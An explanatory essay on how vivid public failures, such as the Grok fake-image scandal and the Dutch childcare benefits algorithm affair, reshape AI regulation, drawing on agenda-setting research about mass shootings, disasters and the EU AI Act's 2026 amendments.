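# How single vivid failures redraw the boundaries of AI rules

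## What the boundaries of AI rules are and how an event can move them

Legislators set the boundaries of a law on artificial intelligence by defining which technology it covers, which uses it forbids, who must comply, and which failures a company must report. They do this before they know which system will fail next, and they may change the boundaries after a system fails in public.

The European Union did so in 2026. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, originally banned eight practices, and making fake nude pictures of real people was not one of them. In late December 2025 Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, gained a picture-editing function. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of sexualised fake images of women and girls on the social network X. The Act now bans ten practices, and the two additions took effect on 2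 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The scandal explains only part of the change, because the Commission had proposed amendments to the Act a month before the images appeared, and most of what those amendments did had nothing to do with Grok.

### Five kinds of boundary

The AI Act is a useful example because it contains every kind of boundary that a failure can move: a definition of the technology, a list of uses, a numerical threshold, an assignment of duties, and a description of reportable events.

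The definition, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces, covers a machine-based system that runs with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It includes systems that never change after installation, since learning in use is optional. Because the system must infer, software that cuts benefit payments by a formula officials wrote by hand can fall outside the definition even if it does a great deal of damage. Nobody can say with certainty where inference begins. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warns against applying the definition mechanically. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the meaning, so this boundary can move without legislators changing the text.

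Most duties under the Act depend on what a system is for. The Act bans some uses outright, which it calls prohibited practices. Social scoring is banned only when it meets several conditions. For example, the system must evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal traits, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act allows other listed uses, called high-risk, if the companies and agencies involved meet set duties. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* gives the full list, which covers eight areas. It includes software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, and software that scores people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

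Such lines can be very fine. In a European Commission example, software that invites people to preventive health screenings is high-risk if it also checks whether they are eligible. It falls outside that entry if it only identifies people who need preventive care and nobody uses its output to set priorities.

A threshold replaces such judgements with a number. For general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and serve as the base for other products, the Act uses the amount of computation used in training. Above 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate a model by decision, whatever its training computation, and can change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation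 that does not require reopening the law. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, gives a looser figure of 10²³ operations as the indicator that a model is general-purpose at all, though models below it may still qualify and some above it may not. A computation threshold is easy to check in advance, but it measures the size of a training run and only indirectly the harm a model can do.

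The actors a rule names determine who is responsible for a failure. In the Act, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, but someone who uses one privately, outside professional work, is not a deployer. Under the new rules on fake intimate images, the ban on use applies to deployers who set out to make such material, so a private person who makes it for no professional purpose appears to fall outside that ban. Criminal law may still apply to that person, and the provider of the tool has duties of its own.

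An incident reporting duty obliges someone to tell an authority about certain failures within a set time, so it must define which events count. Under the Act, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. According to the text reproduced in *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers of high-risk systems must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident.

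A literal reading can exclude two kinds of event. A power cut that engineers repair by the evening is not irreversible, so it does not count under that heading unless it also causes one of the other harms. A near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, usually leads to none of the listed harms. If a control system issues a dangerous command and an operator cancels it in time, the authorities may never hear of it. US state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, have their own definitions of which events count, which they call critical safety incidents.

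### What the 2026 amendments moved

The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They left most of the Act's boundaries unchanged.

| Boundary | Act as adopted in 2024 | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the technology | Machine-based systems that infer outputs from input | Unchanged |
| Banned uses | Eight | Ten |
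| High-risk uses in the annex | Eight areas, with duties from August 2026 | Same areas, with duties from December 2027 |
| Numerical threshold | 10²⁵ operations in training | Unchanged |
| Actor | Providers, deployers and others in the supply chain | Definitions unchanged |
| Reportable event | "Serious incident" | Definition unchanged; for some systems the report goes to the EU's AI Office |

The two new bans, on non-consensual intimate images and on child sexual abuse material, widened the Act, but other changes narrowed it. AI inside a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, can be high-risk if it is a "safety component". Under the new wording, software that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes does not count as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main regime and told the Commission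 to write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

A delay also acts as a temporary boundary, because a rule covers nothing until it applies. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, reports a delay of 16 months for the listed high-risk uses and 12 months for AI in regulated products. The delay includes the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, so the 15-day reporting duty arguably binds nobody until December 2027, although its wording stayed the same.

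The European Union's legislators gave administrative reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would apply them. No accident prompted it. The Omnibus therefore had at least two causes, a scandal that led to new bans and a compliance problem that led to postponed duties.

### From failure to rule

Grok's images were a vivid failure, meaning a harm or near-harm with an identifiable victim or scene that gets wide public attention. Political scientists use a narrower term, focusing event, for a sudden, visible event that pushes an issue onto the agenda of the public and lawmakers at the same time. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes such events as rare shocks that concentrate harm and can remove the usual barriers to action. They may open a policy window, a short period in which a previously politically impossible proposal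 can pass. The window closes when attention shifts, opponents regroup or another crisis arrives.

People who worry about advanced AI often speak of a "warning shot", meaning an AI incident short of catastrophe that they expect, or hope, will prompt stronger safety measures. The term overlaps with "near miss", which describes only the event itself, but it also implies a prediction that people will act afterwards. They may do nothing, in which case the incident has not worked as a warning shot.

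Attention alone does not produce a rule. Somebody has to decide what went wrong, and that diagnosis largely determines which boundary might change. With Grok, one possible diagnosis was that X had failed to control what circulated on its platform, and another was that it had handled people's personal data unlawfully. The EU already had laws covering both, the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, and Seck and Maier report that investigations under both began almost immediately. Neither diagnosis required a new prohibited practice, which followed only from the further claim that supplying a tool that readily makes such images should itself be illegal.

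Drafters must turn the diagnosis into a rule that covers the system that failed and others like it, and ideally little else. The EU's drafters covered systems built to make the forbidden material. They also covered any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A ban on "nudifier" apps alone would have missed the general chatbot with an image editor that had caused the outcry.

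A new rule is easier to adopt when a bill is already in progress. The Commission had presented the Omnibus in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), so supporters of a ban could attach it to a law that other people wanted for other reasons. The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, which the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported as following global outrage over Grok. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The law was published about seven months after the picture editor was released. Chatham House's study of past crises similarly found that they speed up the use of existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. The 2008 financial crisis led to large reforms partly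 because the regulators already existed. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people but, in the institute's judgement, produced little or no lasting international architecture for similar threats.

Enforcement comes later still, and for the new bans it has barely had time to begin. After that a rule can erode. Legislators may postpone it, narrow a definition or add exceptions, and a government can repeal it. Whether the Omnibus eroded the high-risk rules is disputed. Its recitals contain repeated assurances that the level of protection stays the same. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the Omnibus changed too little. He calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they merely buy time. The list of high-risk uses is unchanged, which supports Raposo's view in the long run. Until December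 2027, however, the delay has a real effect on anyone a listed system misjudges.

### Telling whether the event caused the rule

People often claim that incidents drive AI policy, but few test the claim. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, write that high-profile incidents "have driven policy shifts". They point to the pushback against a British visa-sorting algorithm, an act on AI in job interviews and a California law that makes bots identify themselves, but they name no incident behind either statute. The remark is an aside in a paper about cooperation among researchers, so it would be unfair to expect much evidence for it, but it shows how easily writers can treat a sequence of events as an explanation.

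One way to test whether an event moved a boundary is to compare the text of the rules before and after it. The EU's definition of AI, its list of high-risk uses and its computing threshold stayed the same, so Grok did not change them. The changes left to explain are the two bans, the narrower definition of "safety component" and the delays.

The Commission published its package of simplifications in November 2025, before the picture editor came out, so the scandal cannot have prompted the effort to lighten and postpone the high-risk duties. But The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) calls the ban "direct fallout from the Grok scandal" and traces it to a political deal of 11 March 2026, which followed a push by 57 members of the European Parliament. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March and replaced them with its June text, according to the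 Council of the European Union's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026).

That is good evidence that the scandal put the ban into this particular law, but weaker evidence that the EU would otherwise have had no ban. The recitals refer to the "widespread use" of such tools and do not mention Grok. The Act also requires a regular review of its list of prohibited practices, so the EU could have added the ban without a scandal, though probably more slowly.

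The remaining check is to look at places where the event did not happen. If they adopted the same rule at about the same time, the event was probably not necessary for the rule. This works best for local failures, such as a wrongful arrest in one city or a crash in one state, because similar jurisdictions nearby can be compared. It works badly for Grok, because the images spread wherever people use X. The nearest substitutes are countries that had banned such tools before December 2025 and countries that saw the same images and passed nothing. Even a local failure usually affects neighbouring jurisdictions, because their legislators read the same news. If they copy the rule, the comparison will make the event look less important than it was.

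## Which failures get lawmakers' attention

Long before anyone drafted an AI law, political scientists were studying which events get lawmakers' attention. Their best evidence comes from shootings, storms and earthquakes, and it suggests that terrible events don't reliably lead to stricter rules. Mass shootings in the United States have led to many more gun bills and, in some states, to looser gun laws. Governments that suffered unusually bad natural disasters have generally not reported better preparation for the next one.

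### How an event reaches the agenda

The usual starting point is the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 account of three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, officials learn that something is wrong from statistics, complaints about existing programmes or a sudden disaster. In the policy stream, specialists in agencies, universities and lobby groups develop proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The political stream consists of elections, the public mood and the strength of organised interests. A policy window opens when a problem becomes urgent or the politics shift, and advocates then present their existing proposal as the answer.

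On this account, a disaster can make a problem urgent, but it does not supply a solution. If nobody has a workable proposal ready, the window may close with nothing passed. A proposal that does pass may fit the disaster poorly because its authors had another problem in mind.

In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland took up one part of Kingdon's theory, the sudden disaster, and compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to ask why some get so much more political attention than others. According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the book, that attention depends on news coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many groups mobilise to discuss it, and the tone of the debate about existing policy. This model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, which the slides attribute to there being more politics around earthquakes. When witnesses in Congress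 talked about earthquakes in general, their main subject was the federal programme for reducing earthquake hazards. Hurricane witnesses mostly talked about disaster relief, whether or not they had a particular storm in mind. So when a new earthquake struck, there were already people with a programme to defend and extend, whereas after a new hurricane there were mostly people who needed help.

Oil spills show how much an event can change when lawmakers already have a proposal. In 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and public outrage at the visible damage ended a deadlock that, by Birkland's account, had lasted fourteen years. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

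Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain a different pattern, in which policies barely change for decades and then change a great deal within a few years. Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at once, so they leave the rest to small groups of specialists, typically from an agency, a committee or two and the industry concerned. These specialists share a view of what the subject is about, and the rules change slowly as long as outsiders accept it. An accident can break this arrangement by giving outsiders a different view. Nuclear power is a matter for engineers and utilities while people see it as a source of cheap electricity, but once they associate it with radiation leaks, courts, state governments and protesters also have a claim to be heard. Each newcomer attracts others, and change speeds up. The theory does not predict when this will happen, and the same kind of accident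 may have no effect in one decade and a large effect in the next.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains how people come to see one hazard as an emergency while ignoring another. It starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. People who know little about a hazard also go by what others seem to believe. That is reasonable for each person, but it can spread a mistake through a whole town, in what economists call an informational cascade. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid looking callous or corrupt, which produces a reputational cascade. In both cases more people voice alarm, which makes examples easier to recall and causes more alarm. Campaigners who understand the process can start it on purpose. Kuran and Sunstein call them "availability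 entrepreneurs" and note that their motives may be selfish, altruistic or both.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to a site where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In early 1978 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found low levels of carcinogens in basements but reported that they were not threatening. The local newspaper ran frightening stories anyway, and Lois Gibbs, a resident, went door to door organising protests. She and her neighbours later took a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. The governor, in a close re-election race, agreed to relocate 239 families. Anyone who questioned the health data risked being accused of joining a cover-up. In 1980 the governor's expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but hardly anyone noticed. Congress passed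 the Superfund law that year, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites.

Kuran and Sunstein consider Love Canal a harmful cascade, though they accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing people to deal with long-neglected problems. They also mention that the EPA was already working on an ambitious waste law before the publicity of 1978. Love Canal was crucial to getting the law passed but was not its origin, much as Kingdon would have expected.

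*Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports experiments in which people read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. The amount they would pay to remove the risk did not change even when the risk was ten times larger. If voters and legislators react like this, a failure with an identifiable victim will get more attention than a much more likely harm that nobody can picture.

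### Mass shootings and gun laws

These theories are hard to test by starting with famous laws, because researchers can usually find a disaster somewhere behind each one. Mass shootings allow a better test because their timing is close to random and American states make most of their own gun laws. Researchers can therefore compare states that had a shooting with states that did not.

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from all fifty states between 1990 and 2014, along with 169 mass shootings from 1989 onwards. It counts a shooting if it killed at least four people in one incident unrelated to gangs or other crime, and if at least three of the dead were neither relatives nor partners of the killer. The paper uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state's gun bills after a shooting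 with the change in other states over the same period. The analysis controls for each state's usual level and trend, its economy and population, and whether its legislature was in session. When repeated with invented shootings at random dates, it showed no effect.

In one study, a mass shooting led to about 15% more gun bills in the following year, or 2.4 extra bills in an average state. Yet mass shootings caused only about 0.13% of American gun deaths in the period. By the study's imprecise estimate, about 125 people would have to die in ordinary gun homicides to produce as many bills as one death in a mass shooting. News coverage is a plausible reason. Each hour of gun-related television news after a shooting was associated with 13% more bills, but the deadliest shootings also got the most coverage, so it is hard to separate the effect of coverage from that of the death toll.

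Luca and colleagues hired eight people who didn't know the study's purpose to read summaries of the new laws and mark each one as tightening or loosening gun control. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of loosening laws roughly doubled in the year after a shooting. The researchers found no significant increase in tightening laws under either party.

Luca and colleagues kept the 15% figure when the *Journal of Public Economics* published the study in 2020. Some other figures changed slightly, judging by the summary in UCLA Anderson Review's *The Odd History of Gun Legislation Following Mass Shootings*.

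| In the year after a mass shooting | 2019 working paper | 2020 published version |
|---|---|---|
| Gun bills, all states | +15% | +15% |
| Gun bills, Republican legislatures | +48% | +50% |
| Gun bills, Democratic legislatures | +11%, not significant | +11% |
| Loosening laws, Republican legislatures | +115% | +120% |
| Tightening laws | No significant effect | No significant effect |

The working paper's text gives 115%, but the coefficients in its regression table work out at 123% to 135%, so the published figure is probably better. Either way, the doubling starts from a small number, an average of about one clearly loosening law per state every four years. That count is too low because the readers agreed on a category for only about half of the laws, and the results on direction are based on 37% of them.

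The lack of a measured effect on tightening laws is also uncertain, since the estimate is compatible with anything from about a fifth fewer such laws to about 15% more. Shootings that killed ten or more people did lead to significantly more tightening, under both parties, but that result comes from only eleven cases. The method compares states, so it cannot detect a reaction they all share.

The study establishes fairly well that the amount of legislation and its direction have different causes. A shooting puts guns on the agenda, and the people who control the agenda decide what the problem is. After a gunman killed ten people at Santa Fe High School, Texas expanded a programme that trains teachers to carry weapons, on the theory that armed staff can stop an attacker.

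Chen and Kappelman (2025), in *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?*, used voting records from 2011 to 2022 to estimate the positions of 14,585 state legislators on gun policy. Among the 90 who had a mass shooting in their district (53 shootings in all), the average shift was close to zero, and the data rule out an average above about 0.2 standard deviations. John McKinney, the Republican state senator for Newtown, Connecticut, moved sharply towards gun control after a gunman killed twenty children and six staff at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012. But swings as large as his were just as common among legislators who had no shooting in their district.

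One California Republican told Chen and Kappelman that, according to party leaders, each tweet about gun control would add a million dollars to the cost of defending the seat. They could not confirm the story. Their comparison would also miss a change in views that occurred among legislators everywhere at once. Still, the two studies fit together well. If shootings bring guns onto the agenda without changing many legislators' minds, a majority will mostly pass more of what it already wanted.

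That does not explain why Democratic majorities failed to pass significantly more restrictions. Luca and colleagues suggest that supporters of gun rights were better organised at the time and more likely to write letters and give money. The balance has since changed. UCLA Anderson Review describes the growth of a well-funded gun control movement after Sandy Hook. It cites the Giffords Law Center, a gun control group, which counted 42 state laws that tightened gun rules in 2020 and 14 that loosened them. Those totals do not isolate the effect of shootings, but they are what one would expect if organisation matters. An AI failure could lead to a burst of bills without stricter rules if the best-organised people in the legislature at the time want something else.

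### Disaster relief and disaster preparation

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American television news covered the shooting and ignored the storm, and the US government sent the storm's victims no relief. About a year earlier, a storm of similar size had hit India when there was less competing news. The networks covered it, the US ambassador declared a disaster two days later, and relief followed.

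Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether the pattern holds across 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters get both more coverage and more aid, so simply comparing the two would be misleading. Instead, they used the Olympic Games and "news pressure" (the number of minutes that evening news programmes gave to their top three stories), which both affect coverage but have nothing to do with how much help the victims need.

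A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and about 6 points less likely to get American relief. These are sizeable effects, since only about 10% of the disasters made the news and about 20% got relief. For disasters that make the news only on a quiet day, coverage raised the chance of relief by roughly 70 points, though with a wide margin of error. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points, because some, like the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, would have brought aid whatever else was in the news, and many small ones would never bring it.

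Coverage also depends on the type of disaster. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a drought had to kill 40,000 people to have the same chance of coverage as a volcano that killed one. The bias seems to have lasted. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources and found that foreign coverage favours earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Harms that build up slowly, or have no obvious scene to film, are less likely to be covered.

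News coverage can change what a government does. But in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) found almost no sign that disasters themselves lead to better disaster policy. They studied 85 countries over eight years, using the scores from 1 to 5 that governments gave themselves on 22 activities, such as early warning and public education. They tested whether scores improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries where disasters had been more frequent or more severe than usual for that country. About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but its relationship to disasters was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative.

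The two findings are compatible, mainly because relief and preparation are different decisions. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 within days, and few people object to helping storm victims. Preparation requires budgets, building codes and staff for years after news coverage ends, and politicians get little credit for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, although it estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. The gun studies fit the same pattern, since a legislator can easily introduce a bill alone but needs a majority to pass it.

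The studies also compare different things. Eisensee and Strömberg isolate the effect of news coverage, while Nohrstedt and colleagues measure deaths, losses and the number of people affected, whether or not the events were reported. A drought that killed thousands without news coverage counts as a severe event in their data, though it was hardly a focusing event.

The scores may also hide some real learning, because a government that has just seen its warning system fail may give itself a lower mark than before, even while it is improving the system. Nohrstedt and colleagues checked the scores of only two countries, Swaziland and Chile. An average close to zero is also compatible with large individual effects. Chile and Japan, both rich countries, had comparably severe disasters by their own past standards, yet Chile reported one of the largest improvements in the study and Japan almost none.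 *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, makes the general point that focusing events work differently at different times and in different policy areas.

### Attention to AI

Many failures of automated systems are hard to notice because they cause harm gradually, across separate cases. When a faulty credit model turns people down, each of them sees only their own rejection letter. Someone has to bring the cases together before the public can see the problem.

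*AI incidents and 'networked trouble'* (Shaffer Shane, 2023) describes a case at Twitter, which used an algorithm to crop large pictures. In September 2020 a user posted two long images with Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, and the algorithm cropped both to show McConnell. Other people repeated the test with other faces, and even with characters from *The Simpsons*. Twitter soon announced that it would stop using the algorithm, but no law changed. Shaffer Shane thinks the format of the test was important because anyone could repeat it and a screenshot still made sense in a news story. Grok's fake images had a similar advantage, since anybody on X could see them, but an error buried in a welfare agency's records does not.

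The biggest rise in political attention to AI followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, rather than a vivid failure. In one informal count of AI regulation from 2015 to 2025, regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before the release to 1.00 a month after it. News coverage of AI was unusually favourable at the time, and public interest, measured by web searches, reached its highest level. This suggests that lawmakers do not respond only to alarm. In the same data, more searches predicted more favourable coverage later, but coverage did not predict searches, so journalists may have been following the public.

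The count is weak evidence that ChatGPT caused the regulation. Statistical tests could not show whether public attention led to new rules or whether technology, news and laws all grew together. Someone also decided by hand what counted as an event, and some later events were the final stages of laws that legislators had begun years earlier.

Individual decisions are easier to trace. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT about 120 days after its release. Like the American ambassador in India, it could act without waiting for a legislature, because it already had the powers it needed under the General Data Protection Regulation. The EU's legislators took longer, but they changed what the rules cover.

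The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with duties that depended mostly on what a system was for. The proposal had no rules for models with many purposes, such as writing code, summarising medical notes and drafting advertisements. ChatGPT made this gap obvious while the Act was still under negotiation. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, responded by adding a separate chapter on general-purpose models. It sets basic documentation and transparency duties for nearly all of them and introduces the computing threshold above which extra duties apply. The negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, just over a year after ChatGPT came out.

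The Council adopted its negotiating position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and the text already covered general-purpose AI. National officials had therefore noticed the gap before the public had heard of ChatGPT. But their version left most of the detail for the Commission to settle later, and it had no computing threshold. ChatGPT's popularity probably made the subject more urgent and the rules more detailed. Without it, the Act might well still have regulated general-purpose AI, but less thoroughly.

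A focusing event is usually defined as one that involves harm, but no accident prompted the chapter. ChatGPT fits Kingdon's broader account better, because it made an existing problem impossible to ignore when specialists had already begun working on an answer and a suitable bill was open. If ChatGPT had come out two years later, the Act would already have been in force, and legislators would have needed an amending law to add the chapter, as they did for fake nude images in 2026.

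## Welfare: how official inquiries decide what gets regulated

Between 2013 and 2019, the governments of the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan used software to look for benefit overpayments. Each wrongly accused at least tens of thousands of people. Afterwards the Dutch government set up a public register of its algorithms, Australia strengthened its Ombudsman, and Michigan added a few lines to its unemployment law. The harm was too similar in the three places to explain such different responses, so it helps more to look at who investigated and what they decided had gone wrong.

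### What happened to the Dutch parents

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance. In 2013 the tax authority, which ran the scheme, began using a "risk classification model" to estimate how likely an application was to contain errors (Amnesty International, *Xenophobic Machines*, 2021). According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the model used a few dozen indicators and learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. If earlier inspectors mostly checked foreign parents, most of the errors on file will be from foreign parents, and a model trained on those files can learn to rate foreign parents' applications as riskier.

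The model also used nationality directly as an indicator. One category was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and applicants without Dutch citizenship received higher scores, as DutchNews (2021) reported from Amnesty's research. Accounts differ on whether the model also used second nationality. The yes/no category alone would not have raised the score of a parent with Dutch and Moroccan passports, because that parent is a Dutch citizen. But the tax authority also recorded second nationalities, and it selected people by nationality when it searched for organised fraud. BTW Media warns against reducing these separate findings to a vague complaint about "bias", or treating them as a finding about every parent's file.

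In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority should have deleted its records of dual nationality in 2014, but it still held them for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The tax authority removed nationality from the model in October 2018 and finished deleting the records by mid-2020, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. GDPR Enforcement Tracker lists a fine of €2.75 million against the finance minister in November 2021. In April 2022 the regulator fined the ministry another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. According to DutchNews (2022), the second fine was larger because the blacklist covered more people than just the parents.

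The model only passed the highest-scoring applications to an official, who examined them and made the decision. Many AI rules now call for a human check of this kind, but here it did little good. Amnesty found that the officials received no explanation of why the model had picked an application. They could only ask the parents for more paperwork, already knowing that the model had flagged the application as suspect.

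The rule for recovering money then turned small errors into ruinous debts. The tax authority read the benefits law of 2005 as all-or-nothing, so parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share lost the entire year's benefit. If childcare cost €11,000, the state advanced €10,000, and the parents could prove only €900 of their €1,000 share, they owed the full €10,000. If the benefit had been proportional to the costs they could prove, they would have owed about €90.

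The model was not involved in some parents' cases. A special anti-fraud team targeted whole childminding agencies and stopped their customers' benefits while it investigated. In 2017 the National Ombudsman examined the treatment of 232 of these families and called it disproportionately harsh, but the report changed little.

Parents who went to court usually lost. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. The head of the data protection authority, Aleid Wolfsen, later accused the court of discrimination and called its rulings against the parents unprecedentedly serious, according to DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021). Parliament shared the responsibility, because it had passed the law and, in 2013, had demanded a crackdown after television reports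 about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits. The system was severe partly because that earlier vivid failure had made the state look too trusting.

Parliament investigated the scandal twice, and neither inquiry attributed it mainly to the model. In December 2020 a committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which concluded that the treatment of the parents had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. According to a news article stored in the AI Incident Database, the committee also found institutional bias and said authorities had hidden information from parliament or misled it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned the next month. The second inquiry, which reported in February 2024, described the scandal as part of a longer history of increasingly harsh fraud policy and found failures in the executive, the legislature and the judiciary.

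### Three diagnoses and what each one changed

By then there were at least three official accounts of the scandal, and each pointed to a different remedy.

| Diagnosis | Main proponents | Remedy | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased algorithm | Data protection authority, Amnesty International | Algorithm register | No legal duty to register |
| | | Human rights impact assessment | Government policy; EU duty postponed to December 2027 |
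| | | Algorithm supervisor | At work since 2023 |
| Harsh statute | Ombudsman, government advisory committee | Hardship clause and proportional recovery | Law since 2020 |
| Failed legal protection | Both parliamentary inquiries | Changes to general administrative law | Government still studying algorithmic decisions |

The harsh statute probably explains most of the damage. The anti-fraud team would have stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents even without the model, but a wrongly flagged family in the example above would have faced a bill of only €90 if there had been no all-or-nothing rule. The statute applied to everyone, though, so it cannot explain why parents with foreign backgrounds came under suspicion more often. The use of nationality helps explain that, and the courts' deference explains why the mistakes lasted for years.

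Benefits law changed first. An advisory committee under Piet Hein Donner, a former justice minister, criticised the all-or-nothing approach in November 2019 and again in March 2020. By July 2020 parliament had passed a law that allowed proportional recovery and added a hardship clause. This was five months before the first parliamentary committee reported, so the later fall of the cabinet cannot have caused it. Donner's committee had identified a specific legal provision, and the finance ministry could draft a replacement without settling any larger question about automation.

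The register has a more mixed origin. In a September 2025 letter to parliament, the Dutch interior ministry traced it partly to a motion by the opposition politician Jesse Klaver, which came out of parliament's debate on the childcare inquiry (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). But the idea was older, since Amsterdam and Helsinki had opened public registers in September 2020.

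Dutch judges had also raised the issue of transparency in a case that no vivid failure had prompted. SyRI, short for "system risk indication", combined data from several government bodies to find people at higher risk of committing welfare or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued over the law that authorised it, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down that law. The court accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud, but it found SyRI too opaque for anyone to check and held that the law violated the right to private life. It did not need to find that anyone had been wrongly accused. The ruling affected only one programme, however, and in 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a broader data-sharing law that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

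The childcare scandal turned a local experiment into national policy and led to the creation of an algorithm supervisor, a department of the data protection authority that has coordinated oversight of risky algorithms since 2023. It is less clear how much of this is binding.

### What Dutch agencies must do in 2026

Parliament has repeatedly asked for a compulsory register. In a 2023 motion, MPs noted that registration was not binding and that many algorithms were missing, according to the record of the debate from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. A large majority later voted for a motion to make registration and a human rights assessment mandatory for new high-risk algorithms in central government, the trade magazine Computable reported. The interior ministry looked into a legal duty to register algorithms and told parliament in September 2025 that it was too early for one. Officials had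 advised that it would slow registration and take a lot of time and money.

Registration has grown anyway. The register held 675 algorithms in January 2025 and 1,450 in June 2026, by which time 513 organisations had joined, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions and Utrecht 45. Amstelveen and Nieuwegein had not joined, and Alkmaar had joined without publishing anything. Nobody knows how many algorithms Dutch authorities use in total, so it is unclear how complete the register is. The finance ministry planned to register the tax and customs services' algorithms during 2025, but those of the benefits service, which now handles childcare benefit, only in 2026.

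*Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (Aerdts and Van der Burg, 2026), a July 2026 letter from the two responsible ministers of state, sets the end of 2026 as the target for registering central government's risk-selection tools. Agencies may leave out selection criteria that fraudsters could exploit. This exception is reasonable, but it could hide the kind of information that mattered most in the childcare case, where nationality was one of the indicators. The letter also mentions an evaluation that found the human rights assessments vary greatly in depth. The AI Act will require public bodies to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights, but not before December 2027.

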